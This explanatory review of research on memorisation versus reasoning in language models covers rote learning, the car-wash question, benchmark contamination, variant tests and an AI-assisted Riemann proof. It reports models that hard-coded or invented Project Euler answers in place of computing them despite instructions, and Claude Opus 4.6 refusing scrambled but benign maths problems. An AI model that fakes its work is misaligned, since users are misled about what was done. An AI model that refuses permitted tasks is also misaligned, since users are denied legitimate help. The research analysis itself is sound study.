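Evidence on ordinary rewording is mixed. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and used GPT-4o to write two new versions of each. One used different words, and the other was an indirect version that described the main people or things instead of naming them. Across six models, average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Qwen3-235B, which did best on the originals, fell from 83.3% to 69.8% on the reworded questions and 68.8% on the indirect ones.

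These averages are unreliable. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the reworded questions, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.2% on the originals. That score is close to guessing among four options and implausibly low for such a model, so the researchers may have misread its answers. Their breakdown by subject also gives a different average for the originals, 66.0%. With so few questions, a difference of several points can arise by chance. The indirect questions are also inherently harder, because a model must first work out what they refer to.

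Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. Their test was much larger, with eight answers to every question. Together with the results for names, these findings suggest that recent models handle ordinary rewording well but have more trouble when a question uses an unfamiliar name or reverses the direction of a fact.

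### Using facts learned by rote

Facts a model learned in a single fixed form can still become useful. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) trained models in two stages. Each model first memorised pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless token, as in "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". There were 100 pairs for each of five relations, such as a person's mother or a book's author, and each relation had its own token. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

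After 20 epochs of the first stage, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 36% of ordinary questions correctly. It then trained for one epoch on 50 facts per relation, with one question wording for each relation, and its accuracy on unseen wordings rose to 76%. With ten wordings in training, accuracy reached 91%. The model could also answer questions about pairs it had seen only with the meaningless token, and questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. All eight models tested, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially after the second stage.

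More thorough memorisation led to better results. For the author relation, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three epochs of rote learning, 89% after six and 98% after ten. Part of the early improvement came from the model storing more facts, since it could recall only 48% of the authors with the original token after three epochs but all of them after six. Further repetition still improved accuracy on new wordings. With enough rote learning, fine-tuning on a single fact gave an accuracy of about 75%.

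The second stage failed when the model had memorised the pairs of names without the meaningless token between them. Wu and colleagues found that, during the second stage, the model's internal state for the token became more similar to its state for the ordinary questions. The model had apparently learned what the token meant, which made all the pairs stored with it available at once.

This also helps explain why rote learning worked here but failed with the biographies. "Gene Finley [X]" contains only the person and the relation, and an ordinary question contains both. In a fixed biography, the model linked the employer to a long passage that a question doesn't repeat. Rote learning therefore worked when the question contained the cue the model had learned, so repetition itself was not the obstacle.

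The benefits were smaller for questions that needed more than a change of wording. After rote learning, the researchers trained the model on reverse questions about some of the mother–child pairs, but its accuracy on reverse questions about the other pairs reached only 26%. Accuracy was 1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 100% when the original fact was in the prompt. On questions that combined two facts, accuracy was 14% after up to 15 epochs of rote learning and 36% after 20, compared with 95% when both facts were in the prompt. The experiments also used small sets of invented facts in a uniform format, whereas models learn most facts from ordinary text.

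Making stored facts easier for a model to use can also make the model more likely to misapply them. In a further test, a model memorised 100 mother–child pairs, then trained on statements that the mothers in 50 of those pairs were abusing their children. It extended the accusation to the other 50 pairs, while still correctly answering who was whose mother.

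## Wrong answers from general habits

The model extended the accusation to the other 50 mothers because it had learned a pattern from many examples and applied it too widely, not because it had stored a statement about any of them. Language models make similar mistakes on everyday questions when they apply a habit that usually gives good answers to a case where it doesn't work.

### Walking to the car wash

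A question that spread on social media in February 2026 asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model ten times on behalf of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Five models answered correctly every time, and 33 never did. The usual reason given for walking was that it saves fuel over such a short distance. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose to drive.

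In a study first published in March 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, examined seven models with published parameters. They used three scenarios, each in six wordings: washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. The models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

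score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". At a score of 2, "walk" is about seven times as probable. Six of the seven models scored positive on all six wordings of the car-wash question, and together they got only 9 of 108 prompts right across the three scenarios. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

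Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both in the car-wash question and in a control question about going out for coffee. Distance matters for the coffee, since people walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one. It shouldn't affect the choice for the car wash, so a model that fully took account of the car would have a negative score at every distance. Instead, all seven models' car-wash scores fell gradually with distance, much as their coffee scores did:

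car-wash score ≈ coffee score + a roughly constant shift

The shift was between −2.0 and −10.1, so the need to bring the car moved the models towards driving, but for six of the seven the effect was too weak to overcome their tendency to choose walking for short distances. The table gives results for four of the models.

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car-wash score at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which the model would drive for coffee | Same for the car wash |
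|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B did well because it only slightly preferred walking, even for coffee 10 metres away, not because it gave the car more weight than the other models. It was also unreliable, answering correctly in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test.

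The gradual change with distance suggests a general preference rather than one recalled text. If the models had stored the answer "walk", we wouldn't expect it to weaken steadily as the distance grew, or to follow the same course as answers about coffee. The Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models also came out in 2025, before the question spread, so they can't have memorised it. The car-wash score's dependence on distance is stronger evidence than the similarity between the curves, because any two scores that fall with distance will be strongly correlated.

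### Too much caution

A model can also answer the car-wash question correctly out of habit, if it tends to recommend driving whether or not the car is needed. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

Researchers tested ten models on these pairs in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time when the hidden condition applied, but when it didn't, the model still answered as if it did 18% of the time. GPT-5.4 made this mistake 31% of the time, and human raters 10%. The 10% figure somewhat understates human error, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions.

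Questions like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When the condition applied, the ten models averaged 73% on these questions and at least 92% on every other kind. GPT-5.4 scored 47% on the car wash kind, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 100%.

### Stating the task first

Models that recommend walking usually have the knowledge they need to answer correctly. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away, under six conditions with 20 trials each. With no instructions, the model never recommended driving. When told to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it was right in 85% of trials. Telling it instead about the user, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised accuracy to only 30%. Combining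 the four steps with the user's details raised it to 95%, and adding further background raised it to 100%.

Whether the model answered correctly seems to have depended on how it described the task. In all 17 correct answers under the four-step instructions, it described a task about the car, such as getting it to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it described one about the person. Everything a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so mentioning the car in the task makes "drive" a more likely conclusion.

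Jo did not include a question for which walking was right, so the instructions may simply have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three similar instructions on four other models. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and model clearly improved the model's ability to distinguish the two versions, by about four percentage points. Another instruction told models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable. Given this instruction, DeepSeek-R1 was 31 percentage points more likely to apply conditions that weren't there.

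Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), put the four steps into a prompt of more than 60 lines taken from a job-interview coaching app. With the original short prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 trials. With the long prompt, it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one informal test, the model first recommended walking, then worked out that the car had to be there and recommended driving.

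The experiment doesn't show that length itself was the problem, because the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers between 30 and 60 words. Jo also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so it may not have needed them to reach 100%.

Extended reasoning can also help a model account for the car before it answers. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks tried a version of the question once per setting in several companies' chat apps. GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking with extended reasoning off, and all but GPT-5.4 recommended driving with it on. Claude Opus 4.8 also chose driving in a single run in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*.

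Similar mistakes occur in other everyday tasks. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil but contain numbers that could prompt a calculation, such as a plan to carry water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with the request in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only requests that had already misled a model.

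Wu and colleagues also looked at cases where four of the models had identified the problem but carried out the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact on its own, the models were right more than 90% of the time. This is unsurprising, since they had already identified the problem once, but it confirms that they had the knowledge and did not apply it. The newest models in any of these tests date from the first half of 2026, so the failure rates may not apply to models from late 2026.

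### A familiar diagnosis

Habits can also mislead models in medicine. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models revise a diagnosis when a decisive detail changes. It is named after the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which a familiar approach keeps people from finding a better one.

In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man with a family history of collapsed lungs has sudden chest pain and trouble breathing. In the original, he has had a collapsed lung before, and the right diagnosis is another collapsed lung. In the altered case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can travel to the lungs, and the right diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs.

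Chen and colleagues built 5,383 such pairs from patient records covering 49 diseases. They chose records in which the right diagnosis and its closest rival were almost equally probable. A language model then replaced the details that favoured the right diagnosis with details that favoured the rival. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three other language models agreed with the new diagnosis. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them valid.

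The trap rate measures how often a model sticks to the original diagnosis:

trap rate = pairs in which it gives the original diagnosis both times ÷ pairs in which it gets the original case right

Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 53.6% of the original cases correctly. Its trap rate was 60.9%, meaning that for every 100 original cases it diagnosed correctly, it repeated the same diagnosis on about 61 of the altered versions. It diagnosed about 20 of the altered versions correctly and gave a different wrong diagnosis on the other 19.

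A high trap rate may reflect a fixed preference for one diagnosis rather than a failure to revise a well-founded one. Chen and colleagues treat a right answer on the original case as proof that the model can diagnose the disease, but a model that always diagnosed a collapsed lung in young men with chest pain would also get the original right, and its trap rate on such cases would be 100%. Under either explanation, the model gives the changed detail too little weight, and the test provides no evidence that it is recalling a particular patient. In just under two-thirds of the GPT-5 errors the researchers analysed, the model mentioned the detail but drew the wrong conclusion.

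Chen and colleagues also claim that larger models are no less susceptible, and that scale may make the problem worse. Their data are inconclusive. Among the Qwen3 models, the trap rate fell from 54.2% with 14 billion parameters to 43.5% with 32 billion and 43.3% with 235 billion. In Lingshu, a family of medical models, it rose from 36.7% with 7 billion parameters to 54.2% with 32 billion. However, the smaller Lingshu model got only 15% of the original cases right, so its trap rate is based on a small and unusual selection of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had high trap rates, but their developers have not published the models' sizes.

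Larger Qwen3 models fell into the trap less often, but mostly because they gave a different wrong diagnosis instead. The share of pairs in which the model got both cases right hardly changed with size, at 11.3%, 11.9% and 11.4%. Explicit checks helped more than size did. When Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-32B look for evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis, the share rose from 11.9% to 19.9%. It reached 24.2% when the model could also draw on experience from several hundred training cases.

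### Telling the three causes apart

A stored answer, a spurious feature and an over-broad habit can all produce the same wrong answer. A spurious feature, such as the grass behind a cow, merely tends to accompany the right answer. A model with an over-broad habit relies on a factor that matters in most cases, such as distance when people decide whether to walk, but overlooks a condition that overrides it. Changing the question or the training data should produce different results depending on which of the three is the cause.

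| Change | Stored answer | Spurious feature | Over-broad habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | Recall may fail | Little effect if the feature is still there | Little effect if the cue is still there |
| Stronger or weaker cue | Same answer while the question still resembles the original | Answer follows the feature | Answer shifts gradually, as it does on ordinary questions |
| One training example removed | Answer may disappear | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
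| More training examples | A rule may replace the stored answer, if there is one to learn | Helps if the examples break the correlation | Helps if the examples show the exceptions |

These are tendencies, not strict rules. A model that has seen many versions of a text may recall the answer even when the wording is new, and a network may memorise examples that break a correlation instead of learning from them.

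The car-wash results match the habit column for both wording and cue. Six models preferred walking whatever the wording, and their preference weakened as the distance grew. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 scenarios, each with a strong, medium and weak version of a misleading cue. In one, the car wash was 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue. Neither experiment changed the training data, which would be the most direct way to distinguish a habit from a stored answer.

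MedEinst is less informative because it changes the decisive details but not their strength or the wording around them. A repeated diagnosis could come from a habit of choosing diseases that usually fit the symptoms, or from a feature that happened to accompany the disease in the model's training data.

### Where the causes overlap

A habit could consist of many stored examples. Suppose a model has stored thousands of remarks about walking or driving to shops, schools and stations, and answers a new question by averaging the most similar ones. Its preference between walking and driving would change smoothly with distance. As with near-copies of a photograph, each remark would have a low memorisation score, so the score can't distinguish this model from one that has learned a general rule.

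Memory can also trigger a habit. In April 2026, chorrocks recorded DeepSeek-R1 working out that the car had to be at the car wash. The model then treated the question as a riddle and recommended walking. No known riddle has that answer, but the model may have learned from many memorised riddles to avoid obvious answers. In May, it still described the question as a riddle but recommended driving. The written reasoning may not show how the model reached either answer.

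Models can now memorise the answer to the car-wash question from articles written about it. In another of Opper's polls, Sonar Pro, a model that searches the web, correctly chose to take the car but cited articles about the car-wash test in its explanation. A model trained on such articles could memorise the advice to drive, and might then repeat it to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

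## How tests separate memory from reasoning

Any published test, including the car-wash question, can end up in the training data of later models, along with its answers. This contamination raises a model's score because the model can recall answers it could not have worked out, which hides the failures those questions would have revealed.

Suppose a model could solve a share r of a test's questions without having seen them before, and it has memorised the answers to a share c, regardless of their difficulty. Then

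score = r + c × (1 − r)

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised half of the answers scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. It beats a model that can solve 75% and has memorised none. Contamination also narrows the gap between models' scores. If two models can solve 60% and 80% of the questions, and each has memorised half of the answers, they score 80% and 90%.

### Answers with no calculation behind them

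Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. The early problems have been public for about two decades and are widely discussed online. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) tested three inexpensive models by having them write programs for 992 of the problems, with instructions not to put known answers directly into the code.

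The models often did so anyway, or made answers up. In 38% of the 7,593 programs, the model made no real attempt to calculate the answer. Many programs returned a fixed number. For problems 1 to 100, 44.3% of these fixed numbers matched the published answer, but from problem 401 onwards only 0.1% did. The models seem to have recalled the early answers and invented the later ones. They could instead have worked out the early answers before writing the programs and failed on the later problems, which are harder, but this is less likely because most Project Euler problems need too much calculation for that.

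GPT-5.4 mini's programs returned the right answer to 96 of the first 100 problems, 36 of the next 100 and none of the other 792. A test of only the first 100 would have made the model look almost perfect. In one run, the model wrote a formula that turned a problem's number into a plausible-looking answer, and used it 792 times, getting every answer wrong. Adikari and Herath ran each combination of model and settings only once, so differences between the models may be due to chance.

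### A coding test that leaked

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects, was for a time the standard test of programming ability. A model receives a description of a real bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February.

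One reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's ID, Gemini recited details of the task description and the exact code change.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a specific name that the task description never mentioned. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

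A model that has memorised the original repair can pass even a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this setting around version 4.1. Faulty tests lower scores, but contamination raises them, so a higher score may show only that newer models have memorised more of the repairs.

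Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed". Before each run, Epoch AI deletes the project's later history and cuts off network access so that the model can't look up the human-written fix. This prevents copying during the test but doesn't remove what the model memorised in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. The Decoder reports that the company withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis, which compares models independently, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

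### Completing a hidden question

One way to detect contamination is to show a model the start of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to mathematics tests. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of two models completed word for word after seeing the first 60% of the text.

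| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The two AIME rows come from the same competition a year apart, and the 2025 problems appeared after the Qwen2.5 models. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of each problem, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

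If a model can reproduce the long, unpredictable ending of a question, that is strong evidence that the question was in its training data. Short endings are easier to guess. When shown the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, even Llama completed 17.8% of them. Failure to complete a question is weaker evidence that the question was absent from the training data, because the model may have learned the answer from a reworded copy. A model that can recite a question may still be able to solve it without relying on memory.

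The researchers used these results to explain why reinforcement learning raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 even when answers were rewarded at random, but did not raise Llama's. They argue that random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, including memorised answers, because the training method limits how much each update can change the probability of a token. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.85 can never reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. Only the lower limit takes effect, and it pushes the probability back up.

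To test this, the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. It improved steadily with correct rewards but not with random ones. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because long calculations differ from the word problems in MATH-500, and the correct rewards on the new problems also gave partial credit for nearly right answers. Some of the gain on MATH-500 also came from learning the expected answer format. Newly written word problems would have made a fairer comparison.

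### New numbers in old problems

An equivalent variant of a problem has different wording or numbers but can be solved by the same method. A model that has learned the method should do about as well on the variant as on the original, while a model that has memorised only the original answer should fail on the variant.

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), though stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. It turned 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original problems was towards the top of the range for the new versions. Contamination could explain this, but the originals may also have happened to be slightly easier, which would have raised every model's score because all were tested on the same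 100. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, did almost equally well on the original and new problems.

Scores also varied among the 50 sets of new problems, by more than 12 points for the model Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. But each set had only 100 problems, so a model with an 80% chance of solving each one, whatever its names and numbers, would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst sets by luck alone. The variation is therefore poor evidence that the models had memorised anything.

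The most widely discussed result came from adding an irrelevant clause to each problem. For example, a question about the number of apples in three baskets might mention that five of the apples are small. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and some models did much worse. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Even if they are right, a model could fail this way without having memorised particular problems. School exercises rarely contain useless numbers, so it could have learned a general habit of using every number it is given.

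Ambiguity is another possible cause, since a reader may reasonably assume that a detail is there for a purpose. A March 2026 replication tested this with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses had never been published, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Across all 945 problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. On those problems, accuracy fell by no more than two points, which could be due to chance.

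One clause that passed the check described a discount for buying at least 50 items, which did not apply because the question was about a smaller purchase. One that failed described how some three-point baskets in a basketball game were later counted as two-pointers, which could well change the total.

The repetition's clauses may differ from the original ones, and its 117 problems are too few to rule out a small effect. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the checking instead, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the two models' judgements agreed only weakly. The fall still nearly disappeared with either set of clauses. A language model may also tend to keep the clauses that other language models easily ignore. Some of the rejected clauses, such as one giving last month's price, would probably not mislead a careful reader, so the check may have removed some genuine mistakes. Even so, ambiguity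 probably accounts for much of GPT-4o's original fall.

### Alice's brother

Ambiguity is a less plausible explanation for the results in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026). Models were told how many brothers and sisters Alice has, and had to work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers changed only the numbers, which never exceeded seven.

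GPT-4 solved one version of the problem almost every time and another almost never, a difference too large to be luck with 60 attempts at each. If the failures came from ambiguity about whether the siblings shared the same parents, the model should have had trouble with every version. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there were in total. That question has the same numerical answer as the original, and models solved it whatever the numbers, so they could parse the problem and do the addition.

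GPT-4 had therefore not learned a method that worked regardless of the numbers. This failure to generalise doesn't show what the model relied on instead. The model might have recalled similar problems or learned a habit that certain numbers triggered.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did clearly better, but their accuracy still varied from version to version. The paper appeared in January 2026, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

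The Alice problem can leak into training data too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on versions published before its release than on later ones, and Llama 3.1 8B went from near zero to high accuracy after training on Alice problems. A high score on a familiar version therefore doesn't prove that a model has overcome the weakness.

### The same problem in disguise

Researchers can also change how a problem's text looks without changing its logic or numbers. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated examples. It replaces letters throughout each puzzle while keeping the grammatical patterns intact. The best score was about 0.59 on the original puzzles and 0.48 on the disguised ones.

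Much of this loss may occur because models rely on knowledge of the languages rather than on memorised puzzles. A model that already knows Turkish can translate a Turkish sentence without working out any rules, but that knowledge is of little use once the letters have changed. Khouja and colleagues found a similar loss on puzzles that had not yet been published, so contamination can't be the only cause. The disguise also makes the puzzles themselves slightly harder, lowering performance by 5.7% in a trial with 172 people.

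*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) tested models on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 after changing the text in 13 ways. Some changes reversed the order of the words, some wove two problems together, and others wrote the text back and forth across a grid. Where a change needed decoding, the prompt explained how to undo it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by as much as 53% for models with published parameters.

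Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, which is neither a failure of reasoning nor a sign of memorisation. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its restrictions.

The other drops in score are also weak evidence of memorisation. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns. The problems and answers were the same, so the difference must come from reading the text. Some of the changes to the text split words into single letters, which breaks up the usual tokens. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a length limit, which penalises a model that uses much of its answer to decode the question.

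The small falls in GPT-5.4's and Gemini's performance don't rule out memorisation either, because a model that has decoded a problem can still recognise it and recall the answer. The results show that these two models don't need the usual wording, but not that they would solve a new problem equally well.

### Removing the right option

*On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93% across 16 models, with smaller drops in models trained for reasoning. Several large models did worse than random guessing.

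Replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers" prevents a model from choosing an option just because it has memorised that option as the answer, but the model can still use memorised facts. Asked for the capital of Australia and offered Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers", a model that has memorised "Canberra" can still answer correctly.

Scores can fall for reasons other than reliance on memory. A model that doesn't know the answer has to rule out every other option, which is harder than recognising the right one. "None of the other answers" may also have been wrong in most of the questions a model trained on, so the model may have learned to avoid it. That would explain why some models did worse than guessing.

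Comparing public and private questions is more informative. Models lost more accuracy on MMLU, which is widely available online, than on a private collection of questions. Both sets had the same new option, so the extra difficulty and any tendency to avoid that option should have affected accuracy on both similarly. Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute the additional loss to partial contamination. But the models scored slightly higher on the private questions before the change, so any contamination did not make the public test the easier one.

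### Chess positions that nobody has played

Researchers rarely know what is in a model's training data, but they can estimate how familiar a chess position is. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from well-known openings that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The second arose after ten random moves by each side, and the third had pieces placed at random. The table shows how often, in per cent, two models suggested an illegal move when they used as little reasoning as their settings allowed.

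| Positions | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known openings | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| After random moves | 8.2 | 17.0 |
| Pieces placed at random | 51.6 | 72.0 |

The rules of chess are the same in every position. A player who has fully learned them might choose weak moves on an unfamiliar board, but should still choose legal ones. Pleiss and colleagues therefore regard illegal moves as stronger evidence of poor generalisation than weak moves.

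However, illegal moves are also easier to make in the random positions. The player to move can start in check, which makes most moves illegal, whereas a player who ignores check in a quiet opening position will usually still make a legal move. A model that had learned how each piece moves but often failed to account for check would therefore do much worse on the random boards, even if it had not memorised any openings. Comparing positions with the same number of legal moves would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of difficulty.

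Some of Claude's failures were also errors of notation. Across the three sets, 14.4% of its answers did not give the move in a valid form. Pleiss and colleagues counted these answers as illegal, and they make up nearly half of Claude's illegal answers. Gemini rarely made such errors. Pleiss and colleagues found the same general pattern when they used a second notation.

Reasoning helped GPT-5 on all three sets of positions. The researchers used a strong chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, and gave illegal moves a large penalty. A moderate amount of reasoning reduced the average loss by 77% in the well-known openings and 65% in the random positions. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised. The figures don't establish this, because the random positions are also harder, and that alone could explain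 why reasoning helped less there.

### A proof that did not exist before

None of these tests measures whether a model can solve an unsolved problem. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked with Claude for about six weeks, choosing which approaches to pursue while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge wrote that near the end, Claude "far outpaced me".

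The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later. They used several independent checking programs and confirmed that the proved theorem is the Riemann hypothesis.

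Claude can't have recalled the proof, because no earlier proof existed. It could have learned from its training data that most mathematicians believed the hypothesis, but that would not have helped it pass the check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the statistical workings of AI models with Lean's strict application of logical rules. Lean would reject an argument that resembled a proof but had a gap in its logic.

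The proof is strong evidence against the view that language models can only reproduce solutions from their training data, because combining known results into a new proof is different from repeating a stored solution. It doesn't show that Claude worked without memory, since Claude could draw on known theorems and methods. Alpöge's guidance also contributed to the proof.

Such a result can coexist with failures on simple questions, partly because a proof allows many attempts. Suppose each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of success, and a checker rejects every wrong attempt. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Mint reports that Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, which could include many failed attempts. A model that answers a riddle once, with a 90% chance of being right, fails one time in ten. In most of the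 tests of simple questions, nothing checked a model's answer before the researchers marked it.

The models and settings also differ. GPT-4o had no extended reasoning, and the chess results for Gemini and Claude came from their lowest reasoning settings. These failures don't show how well the version of Claude that Alpöge used would have answered the same questions if given weeks to work on them.

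An altered version of a well-known problem can lead a model to repeat the answer to the original. In the reversed Monty Hall problem, for example, the familiar advice to switch doors sounds convincing but is wrong. An open problem doesn't carry this risk, because there is no finished solution to recall. If the model uses a method that doesn't apply, its proof will fail when checked.
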